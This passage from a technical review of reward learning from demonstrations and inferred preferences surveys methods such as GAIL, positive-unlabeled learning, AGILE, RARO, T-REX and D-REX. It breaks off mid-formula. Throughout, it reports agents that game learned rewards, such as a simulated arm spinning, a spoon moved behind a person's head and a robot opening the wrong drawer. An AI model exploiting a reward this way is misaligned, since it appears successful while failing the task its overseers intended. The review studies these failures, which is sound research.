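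The two versions should differ in how much the reward reflects the demonstrator's style, although the experiments didn't test this. When the agent's episodes get the wrong instructions, every positive example still comes from the demonstrator and every negative one from the agent, so style predicts the label as well as success does. When the demonstrations get the wrong instructions, the same episodes serve as both positive and negative examples, so the demonstrator's habits can't predict the label unless they vary with the task. The finished-episode detector has the same advantage.

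This suggests changing the rule for inferred preferences so that it compares human demonstrations with each other. For the instruction to make a waterfall, a program could label a clip of someone making a waterfall as better than a clip of someone looking for a cave. The BASALT teams had demonstrations of both tasks, and Novoseller and colleagues had recordings of people looking for caves and of people chopping trees, but none of them tried this. The main danger is that a reward model could tell the tasks apart by the scenery, such as whether there is rock or water on the screen.

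A finished-episode rule would label a complete demonstration as better than the same demonstration cut short. This resembles NotYourRL's rule, which ranks later clips above earlier ones, but it uses whole attempts, so the model could base its reward on how many logs someone had collected. The model would also learn to reward anything else people do at the end, such as standing still before they stop recording.

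### Ending attempts before they succeed

Actor early stopping, the addition to GAIL described earlier, reduces false negatives by ending the agent's attempts before they contain many successful frames. For example, suppose the block is in the air in half of the demonstration frames, and a competent agent lifts it at step 100 of 200. Half of the agent's frames also show the lifted block, so the ideal log-odds reward is the same whether or not the block is lifted. If each attempt instead ends 10 steps after the lift, only 10 of the agent's 110 frames show the lifted block, and the reward is 2.3 higher for those frames than for the others.

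It is difficult to know when to stop an attempt. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* restarts an attempt when the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for that attempt for 10 steps in a row. The paper compares this rule with always stopping after 50 steps and with using the true task reward to decide when to stop. The tasks were lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another cube.

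Stopping based on the true reward worked best, but like oracle filtering, it requires the success signal that is missing. The adaptive rule reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed limit could be very effective, but the same limit didn't suit every task, and performance on stacking was very sensitive to the limit chosen.

The adaptive rule depends on a discriminator that already responds to success. If its score mostly reflected style, the rule would end attempts when the agent looked like the demonstrator and leave clear successes in the data. This may be part of why early stopping wasn't enough when there were extra blocks on the table.

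When preferences are inferred, a program could let the attempt continue but exclude clips from after the stopping point. That would matter in Minecraft, where an agent that had to restart after its first log would never practise finding a second. No one has tested this version, and it suits tasks with a single moment of success better than tasks like chopping trees, where successes occur throughout the attempt.

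### Treating the agent's behaviour as unlabelled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) change what the labels mean. They treat demonstrations as examples of success but leave the agent's data unlabelled, because the data are an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Statisticians already had methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples.

Let D be the classifier's probability that a moment shows success, and let η be the share of successes in the agent's data. The average loss over all of the agent's data is a weighted average over its successes and failures, so

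(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on all agent data − η × loss on successes

The program can't pick out the agent's successes, but it can use the demonstrations in their place. This gives the training loss

η × the average of −log D over demonstrations + max(0, the average of −log(1 − D) over agent data − η × the average of −log(1 − D) over demonstrations)

Suppose η is 0.5 and the classifier gives 0.9 to demonstrations and to the agent's successes, and 0.1 to the agent's failures. The average of −log(1 − D) over the agent's data is 1.20, mostly because the successes score highly. The same average over the demonstrations is 2.30, and subtracting half of it leaves 0.05, which comes from the failures. There is therefore almost no penalty for scoring the agent's successes highly.

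The "max" prevents the classifier from completely separating the demonstrations from the agent's data. If it scored every demonstration high and all agent behaviour near zero, the second term would fall below zero, and the algorithm would reverse that part of the update. In effect, the classifier has to count some of the agent's data as successes.

Xu and Denil tested this on simulated robots with demonstrations from a trained program. On a simple walking task, all the methods performed nearly as well as that program. On lifting a banana-shaped object, their method also came close to the program's performance and learned much faster than GAIL. On stacking cubes, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but didn't reach the best possible performance.

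They also tested the lifting classifiers on held-out demonstrations. As the agent improved, GAIL's discriminator gave these a falling probability of success, while their classifier continued to label them all as successes. Both correctly rejected held-out failures. GAIL's discriminator therefore still captured something about the task, even as it increasingly favoured the demonstrations it had trained on.

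The method needs a value for η, which should rise as the agent improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed. When it was too low, the classifier labelled everything a failure, and when it was too high, it labelled everything a success. The best value for lifting was 0.5, but they note that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also fixed η at 0.5.

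There is a deeper limitation, because the method uses demonstrations to stand in for the agent's successes. This is accurate only if the two look alike. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest at

D(x) = η × p(x)/q(x)

as long as this is below 1, where p and q are again the frequencies of x in the demonstrations and the agent's data. So the ideal classifier still depends on the same ratio as GAIL's. In the earlier worked example, where the later agent succeeds 90% of the time but seldom shows the demonstrator's style, a plain success would get a D of about 0.11. A stylish failure would get the maximum. The method stops penalising the agent for succeeding in the demonstrator's manner, but it still penalises success in a different manner.

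It did work better than GAIL when the irrelevant objects on the table had different shapes in the demonstrations and the agent's attempts. Those shapes distinguished all of the agent's images from the demonstrations, so the classifier couldn't use them to separate one part of the agent's data as success. A habit that the agent shows only some of the time, such as a steady camera, could lead the classifier to count the wrong part as success. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which part it counts depends on the classifier's bias, not on the loss.

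A version for inferred preferences would take the average loss over pairs of a demonstration and an agent clip, then subtract η times the average loss over pairs of demonstrations. This follows from the same algebra, but none of these papers tests it. In the ideal case, it would still rank clips by p/q.

*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the idea to agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, and warns that treating all unlabelled examples as negative introduces a systematic bias. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies it to language models, treating a stronger model's answer as the positive example and leaving the smaller model's own answers unlabelled.

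### Discarding the highest-scored behaviour

A simpler remedy is to guess which of the agent's attempts succeeded and leave them out of the negative examples. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) does this in AGILE, a method for training agents to rearrange coloured blocks on a grid. The reward model takes an instruction and an image, and learns to tell correct arrangements from the agent's arrangements, which serve as negatives. Before each update, AGILE ranks the agent's arrangements by the reward model's score and drops the highest-scoring ones from the negatives.

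The best setting kept only the lowest-scored 25% as negative examples. Keeping more made the agent learn faster at first, but its performance declined after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping too few could remove the most informative negative examples from the reward model's training, so the researchers recommend tuning the share for each task. With the 25% setting, the reward model agreed with the true reward up to 99.5% of the time, and the agent followed 99.5% of instructions about where to put blocks relative to each other.

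The reward model also remained useful after training. Bahdanau and colleagues froze it and made all red squares immovable, which cut the agent's success on instructions about red squares from 98% to 52%. Further training with the frozen reward model raised success to 69.3%. The agent had to find new ways of carrying out the instructions, so a reward for repeating its old movements wouldn't have helped.

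However, AGILE avoids much of the problem of manner because its positive examples are finished arrangements, with no record of how anyone produced them. In a method that learns from whole demonstrations, discarding the agent's best-scored clips could fail if the reward model has already learned to reward style. The filter would then discard the agent's stylish clips and keep its plain successes as negatives. The filter would be easy to apply to inferred preferences, but it would probably have to start early, while the score still depends mainly on the task.

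### Allowing ties

If an agent's clip is as good as a demonstration, the correct label is a tie. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tested ties in RARO, a method that trains a language model to solve problems using only expert answers. A critic compares an expert answer with the model's answer to the same question, and either picks one as the expert's or labels the pair a tie. Its reward is 1 for a correct pick, 0 for a wrong one and, in the best setting, 0.55 for a tie. The critic therefore maximises its expected reward by choosing a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The model gets a reward of 1 when the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

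On a set of mathematics problems, a small model trained with the tie option answered 41.3% correctly, against 38.6% without it. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.9 points, so the difference could be chance. Even if the gain is real, ties only partly solve the problem of false negatives. The critic receives a higher reward for identifying the expert than for declaring a tie, so if it can recognise the expert's style, training does not encourage it to call two correct answers equal.

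Giving every pair a small chance of being a tie doesn't help either. *TAD* similarly trains its discriminator towards 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student instead of 1 and 0. In theory this limits the log-odds reward to between −2.2 and 2.2, but it leaves the order of the clips unchanged. Ties would correct the order only if they were assigned to the pairs in which the agent had succeeded, which again requires some way of recognising success.

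### Comparing demonstrations only with early clips

The remaining option is to stop labelling the agent's behaviour before it becomes good. Ibarz and colleagues did this in their Atari experiments by labelling only the first batch automatically, but they did not compare it with automatically labelling later clips as well.

Recent work on language models has tested the milder change of mixing old behaviour with new. RARO takes half of its critic's examples from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, and accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also stores examples from earlier rounds to keep training stable.

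Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, isolated the effect more carefully. They trained two small language models to imitate a stronger one, using a discriminator fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss. Replacing half of each discriminator batch with older comparisons raised the average scores from three automatic judges by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, with the same number of training examples. But the older comparisons came from only the 16 most recent of several hundred training steps, so most of the old answers came from a model nearly as good as the current one. The gain probably came from steadier training, which was the researchers' aim, and is little evidence about false negatives.

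Training the reward model only on early clips would keep it rewarding success, but it would learn nothing about what the agent does later. The agent might then find behaviour that scores well without doing the task, as it apparently did in BabyAI when the discriminator trained only on demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues had a judge to correct such mistakes, but a method without one would need another source of corrections.

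## Can a reward model predict preferences well and still miss the task?

A reward model can fit perfectly correct labels and still reward the wrong thing, in which case corrections would not help much. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a program to label comparisons according to the true reward, so no label depended on who had produced the behaviour. The reward models predicted new comparisons well, but agents trained on them mostly failed, a problem they call reward misidentification.

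### Accurate models, failing agents

The team used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it at six levels of randomness, from never taking random actions to always taking them. The largest training set had 324 recordings, and pairing each with every other gave 52,326 comparisons. The test set had 1,770 comparisons from 60 other recordings.

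The table shows averages over three runs. The last two columns give the total learned reward for the agent trained on the learned reward and for the agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward, own agent | Learned reward, true-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
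| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

More data helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set. In Reacher it rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and in Itch Scratching from 0% to 1.3%.

The last two columns show that, on all three tasks, the agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the agents trained on the true reward, despite doing the task worse. This rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the learned reward was fine and the agents failed to maximise it. In that case, the agents trained on the true reward would have scored higher on the learned reward too.

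The same check had a different result for HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run. With the largest dataset, the learned reward was 816 for the agent trained on the true reward and 191 for the agent trained on the learned reward, so Tien and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning. They attribute the better reward model to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input.

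### What the agents did instead

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, states with a high reward also had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model had learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus was harmless at the moderate speeds in the recordings. If, for example, the bonus were 0.1 per unit of speed and the reward for reaching the target were 1, the bonus would be at most 0.5 at recorded speeds of up to 5, but it would be 5 at a speed of 50. The test comparisons couldn't reveal this problem because they contained no arm spinning that fast.

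In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction nearly always brought it closer. The reward model had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of a smaller distance to the mouth. The Itch Scratching agent made a similar mistake about direction, and also turned the last section of its arm in circles because the model rewarded the movement of two joints.

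None of these faults came from a demonstrator's manner. The Feeding error involved misusing a relevant measurement, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, so excluding irrelevant features would not have prevented it.

### Irrelevant features, noise, hidden causes and model size

Tien and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the reward model also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance improved almost steadily as the team removed these irrelevant inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the main error there involved a relevant one.

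The experiments simulated four imperfect judges. One made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, one gave less weight to early moments, one skipped pairs where both recordings were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the agents became much worse. The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and the reward model trained on its labels was at least as accurate on the test set as the one trained on perfect labels. Adding more of these noisy comparisons seemed to make the agents worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed.

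**Hidden causes.** When the reward model in Feeding couldn't observe the food, the agent's success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food either, so the missing information harmed the reward model and not the agent. (The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so results in Feeding evidently vary a lot with the details of training.)

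Increasing the reward model's size steadily improved the agents only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance rose at first as the model grew, then fell below that of the smallest model. With small datasets, larger models did worse.

In Itch Scratching, perfect labels, more data, a larger model and fewer irrelevant inputs still didn't produce an agent that could scratch. Performance improved greatly only when the team added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. The model could in principle have inferred this from the tool's position, movement and force, but simpler correlations were apparently easier to learn.

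### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Tien and colleagues also compared the learned and true rewards directly, using a measure called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it to evaluate a reward without training an agent. It works in three steps:

1. Remove differences that can't affect the best behaviour, such as a bonus for each step towards a tree with a matching penalty for each step away.
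2. Choose a sample of steps from the environment, called the coverage distribution, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards on that sample.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. For a step from s to s′ by action a, the adjusted reward in step 1 is

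R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts future rewards, and the capital letters are random states and actions. If a reward includes a bonus for arriving at s′ and a penalty for leaving it, the first term in the brackets contains the penalty and cancels the bonus.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by maximising the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to the distance multiplied by a number K, which is large if the trained agent makes some step much more often than that step appears in the sample. If the agent makes steps that the sample doesn't contain, the proof gives no limit.

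A deliberately misleading reward called Mirage demonstrates the problem in a maze where the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant point, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on steps from an expert and 0.017 on steps from a random policy. On the random policy's steps, a good reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069, so Mirage looked closer to the true reward. But an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Mirage's distance was much larger, at 0.397, when measured on a mixture of expert and random steps.

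EPIC has other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the adjustment in step 1 evaluates a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where its values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, so two rewards separated by a small distance can still disagree seriously about which behaviour is best.

On the Feeding task, Tien and colleagues calculated the EPIC distance between the true reward and reward models of two sizes, using both the models' training data and the steps taken during reinforcement learning.

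| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance on steps during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Trained on noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The noisily trained reward looked closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the steps the agent took later. Distance on the training data mostly reflects common situations, so an error in a rare situation hardly affects it. But an agent seeks the highest reward, so if the error makes a rare situation look valuable, the agent goes there and the situation becomes common. Tien and colleagues also found that the noisily trained reward led the agent further from the training data.

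They don't explain why noise would bring the learned reward closer to the true one on the training data. It may be because, as Skalse and colleagues proved, mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model give information about the size of the gaps in value. The differences are small, though, since all four distances in the first two rows correspond to correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Network size had a larger effect. On the steps taken later, the larger network's reward was essentially uncorrelated with the true one.

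### Keeping the agent close to the training data

Learned rewards may go wrong outside the training data, so Tien and colleagues penalised the agent for leaving it, but the agents did even worse. They trained a discriminator to tell the reward model's training data from the agent's behaviour, and reduced the learned reward by a penalty based on the discriminator's output. None of the four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The discriminator stayed fixed while the agent learned, so the agent could exploit the discriminator's mistakes as well as the reward model's.

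A similar penalty has since worked elsewhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy that already behaves acceptably, and penalise the agent for reaching different situations or acting differently in them. The better the learned reward correlates with the true one under the base policy, the weaker the penalty needs to be. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), its strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is that correlation. This factor falls from 0.44 at r = 0.9 to 0.14 at r = 0.99. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model, the penalty let agents improve on the base policy's true reward. The choice of base policy may partly explain why Tien and colleagues got a different result, because their training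 data included completely random behaviour, and staying close to that offers little protection.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent must walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In good recordings, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so still water predicts success. A reward model could learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

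Their remedy, called IMPEC, places recordings in a single ranked list:

1. The reward model keeps track of how uncertain it is about its own weights.
2. The program picks the recording whose place in the list would reduce this uncertainty most.
3. A judge compares it with recordings already in the list until its place is clear.
4. The program works out how it compares with every other recording in the list, without asking about each pair.

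With the same number of judged comparisons, IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 on an empty grid, and from 8.7 to 17.7 on a grid with lava. It made almost no difference when the agent had to find a particular door, where every method did badly. The evidence is fairly weak because each task had five runs and only one of the six improvements was clearly beyond chance. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, 2 failed with IMPEC and 6 with ordinary comparisons, but that difference could also be due to chance.

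The ordinary method also improved with more data, but it still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons and became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500. IMPEC had used 300, including those for ranking.

IMPEC would gain little from the rule that demonstrations rank above agent behaviour, because the rule produces a ranking with only two levels and leaves the program nothing further to work out.

### Asking for reasons

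In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot two cubes and always labelled handling the larger one as better. The larger cube always had the same colour in each task's training data. For picking up a cube, a reward model that learned from images ranked 83% of new pairs correctly, but only 17% when the team swapped the colours. For pulling a cube, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5%.

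Another of their experiments is closer to inferred preferences. For a pushing task, all the better recordings had a blue background and all the worse ones had a grey background, so the background showed which recording was better, just as a compression format or a darker gripper can identify the demonstrator. When the backgrounds were swapped, the reward model's accuracy was 23%.

The remedy was to attach a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation of behaviour, and training encourages the reward model to account for the preference using only what lies along that direction. Training with reasons gave 79% accuracy on the swapped backgrounds. When four cube tasks were trained together with reasons, accuracy was at least 96% on every task after the colours were swapped. Some of that gain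 came from combining tasks in which different colours were correct, which even without reasons raised accuracy on picking up a cube from 17% to 53%.

A program that labels demonstrations as better than the agent's behaviour could also attach a reason, such as "it collected more logs". But nobody would have checked the reason against the two clips, and it would be false for a clip of someone walking between trees.

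### The pairs that are hard to judge

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows that even careful human judgements can produce an accurate but useless reward. Its simulated robot arm starts from a policy that copies demonstrations. At each step, the arm tries 256 variations of that policy's plan and favours those the reward model scores highest.

One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of the arm opening a drawer, without being told which was better. The answers agreed with the true reward on 97.6% of the pairs the researcher could decide, and the reward model trained on them reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs. But when the planner relied heavily on the reward model's scores, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The copying policy alone had opened it in all 10 of its runs. In recordings, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

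The trouble came from the 55 pairs whose members the researcher couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose labelled all 300 pairs with the true reward, the arm opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 difficult pairs instead, the arm never opened the drawer. The planner chooses between nearly identical plans, so it depends on the kind of fine comparison those pairs would have taught.

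One of the main reasons for inferring preferences is that the better clip should be obvious, which makes the label reliable. But an obvious pair may not help the reward model distinguish a good attempt from a slightly better one. DIP-RL also never compares two agent clips, although the agent has to choose between its own possible actions.

Held-out accuracy didn't reveal the problem. A different reward model for the drawer task, trained on 500 artificial labels, was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its predicted rewards had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward across the planner's own options. Using half of those labels on the planner's own behaviour raised the score from 504 to 834.

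### Opening the wrong drawer

Training can also make an agent better at a task while making a particular error more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's true success signal raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the rate of that error. On a real robot, Robometer training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

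Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, close to chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule. If training keeps the agent close to its initial behaviour, an outcome becomes more common when its average reward is above the average for all the agent's attempts. A failure can therefore become more common even if its average reward is lower than that of success. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the overall average was 0.32, so both became more common. The rule correctly predicted the direction of change in all nine of their main experiments, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

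The same rule applies to the earlier worked example, in which the later agent succeeded 90% of the time and showed the demonstrator's style 10% of the time. Its average ideal reward is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 4.39, or about 1.11. A stylish failure earns 4.39, above that average, and a plain success earns 0.75, below it. If the reward stays fixed, mild training would therefore make stylish failures more common and plain successes less common.

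### When the label records the source

These studies of misidentification all used labels about the quality of the behaviour, so they can't show how often a reward model learns the demonstrator's manner. They do show that removing every wrong label wouldn't guarantee that the model learns the task. Held-out accuracy is even weaker evidence of that when preferences are inferred, because it measures how well the model recognises the demonstrator, as NotYourRL's accurate but unhelpful reward suggested. The results on noise are harder to apply to inferred preferences, because Tien and colleagues' simulated mistakes could favour either recording, whereas false negatives always count against the agent's successes.

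DIP-RL's inferred preferences have one advantage, because the method keeps adding the agent's latest behaviour to the data, whereas Tien and colleagues mostly trained the reward model only once. If an agent started moving a spoon behind someone's head, DIP-RL would correctly label those clips as worse than the demonstrations. Adding new behaviour may not be enough, however. In a smaller experiment, Tien and colleagues added 10 new recordings from the agent in each of 50 rounds, labelled them with the true reward and continued training, but the agents still performed poorly.

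Repeated updates can also make an agent competent without producing a reward that can train a new agent well. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues tested the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. The agents that learned alongside its reward scored −5.4 when the reward depended only on the situation and −5.1 when it also depended on actions, about as good as the −5.2 from the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call this a relearning failure. By contrast, a new agent trained in the same maze on a reward learned from preferences labelled with the true reward scored −5.6.

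## Do rankings with more than two levels point to the task?

If a label only records who produced a clip, one remedy is to compare clips from the same kind of source that differ in quality. When people made all the clips, human habits appear in both good and bad ones, so recognising a human doesn't help predict which clip ranks higher. The log-ratio applies to any two levels of such a ranking, so a feature equally common at every level doesn't affect the ideal score.

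Researchers call this approach ranking-based inverse reinforcement learning, where "inverse reinforcement learning" means working out a reward from behaviour. Its success depends on what else changes with quality from one level to the next.

### Demonstrations of different quality

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). T-REX starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and labels a clip from a higher-ranked demonstration as better than a clip from a lower-ranked one. The reward model scores observations without seeing the actions, and learns from these pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss as DIP-RL. The researchers then freeze the reward model and train an agent on its scores.

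For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned a reward from 12 demonstrations ranked by their true scores. The demonstrations came from a program at different stages of its training. The T-REX agent beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. An agent that only learns to resemble its demonstrators would not be expected to outplay them, so these results are better evidence that the reward captures the task than DIP-RL's log counts are.

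A high score still doesn't prove that the reward is right. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 32,346 against 800 for the best demonstration, although the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which no demonstration contained. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side won by much. In Hero, the agent scored nothing. *SPLASH!* (2025) also names Hero and Montezuma's Revenge as long games in which T-REX struggles to learn a good reward.

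Brown and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run. The agent's reward included a standard penalty for large joint forces, and they checked that an agent trained on the penalty alone didn't move forward. The learned reward therefore did more than encourage gentle movement.

The argument for rankings best fits a smaller test, in which the team ranked demonstrations from novice human players by their true scores. All the demonstrations were human, so a reward for looking human would not have helped to tell them apart. T-REX beat the best human demonstration in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pac-Man. Weak and strong players may still differ in manner as well as skill. If the stronger players hesitated less, the model could have learned to reward not hesitating.

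T-REX can work even when the ranking contains mistakes. When crowd workers compared videos of the program's play, their combined answers matched the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. But someone has to watch and judge the demonstrations, which inferring preferences was supposed to avoid.

### Rankings made with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the judge. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), works as follows:

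1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run this policy at several noise levels. At a noise level of 25%, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Label each run as better than any run with more noise.
4. Train a reward model on these labels with T-REX, and train an agent on the reward.

For each Atari game, the team used 10 demonstrations from a partly trained program and ran the copying policy 20 times at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. Every ranked run comes from this policy, so a compression format or a darker gripper can't separate the levels. The table compares each method's agent with the best demonstration it learned from.

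| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: agent | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

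D-REX also beat the best demonstration with two simulated robots, scoring 2,072 against 1,168 with Hopper and 973 against 188 with HalfCheetah, which brings its total to eight of nine tasks. GAIL did better than D-REX in Pong and with Hopper, where it scored 2,700. Both papers report the best of three training runs for each game, so those scores are higher than a typical run would produce.

Brown and colleagues considered whether the D-REX reward might only reward staying alive. They trained other agents with a reward of 1 for every step, and D-REX outperformed them in every game except Pong. They also mapped which parts of the screen affected the D-REX reward. In Seaquest, it fell sharply when the agent was about to collide with an enemy.

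They argue that noise helps to select features, because a feature that is equally common at every noise level probably has no effect on the true reward. This should remove fixed scenery, but it doesn't remove the demonstrator's habits, because noise disrupts habits and skill together. Suppose a demonstrator jumps on 90% of the steps between trees, the copying policy does the same, and random button presses produce a jump on 10% of steps. At 50% noise, the policy jumps on 50% of steps. Jumping and chopping both become more common as noise falls, so the labels support rewarding both.

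### Smoothness instead of success

Noise also introduces jerky movement, because it adds random actions. Suppose a policy that imitates tree-chopping is run with 0%, 50% and 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. Half of the random actions jerk the camera, and none of the policy's own actions do. In a 40-step clip, the camera jerks about 0, 10 and 20 times at the three noise levels, and the chance of collecting a log is 60%, 20% and 0%.

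A model that counts jerks ranks more than 99% of pairs from different levels correctly. A model that looks for logs ranks only 70% correctly, counting half of the ties as correct, because many clips at every level contain no log. Learning about logs would therefore add little to the accuracy of a model that already counts jerks.

Suppose the finished model subtracts 1 for each camera jerk and adds 0.5 for a log. A new agent that collects a log but jerks the camera twice while turning to find the tree scores −1.5, which is lower than the 0 scored by an agent that stands still.

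A learned reward should be less likely to capture smoothness instead of the task when progress is visible at every moment. A robot's forward speed is visible throughout a clip and falls as noise increases, so speed may predict the ranking about as well as smoothness does. This could help explain why D-REX agents outran their demonstrators. When the task is chopping a tree or putting a lid on a pot, the result is visible only occasionally, so smoothness has more of an advantage as a predictor.

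More comparisons of this kind wouldn't solve the problem. Brown and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, about seven random comparisons are enough to rule out 99% of the possible rewards. But comparisons made with noise aren't random. The behaviour with less noise always ranks higher, so a reward for smoothness would agree with nearly all of them.

### How much worse is a noisier run?

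In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) criticise D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. They prove that with three runs, the loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is halfway between the other two. Runs with 0%, 50% and 100% noise therefore get the same pattern of rewards as runs with 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise would usually do little harm.

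The team measured how noise actually affected trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed level at first, fell quickly, and then levelled off near the score of random play. The curve accounted for 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the assumption implicit in D-REX. Their method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), uses this curve:

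1. Train a first reward and a policy with the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, adding noise to the agent's actions so that the reward also learns about noisy behaviour.
2. Run the policy at different noise levels and score each run with the first reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to these scores.
4. Train a new reward model so that its total for each run matches the curve at that run's noise level.

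In symbols, for a run with noise level η, the curve and the loss are
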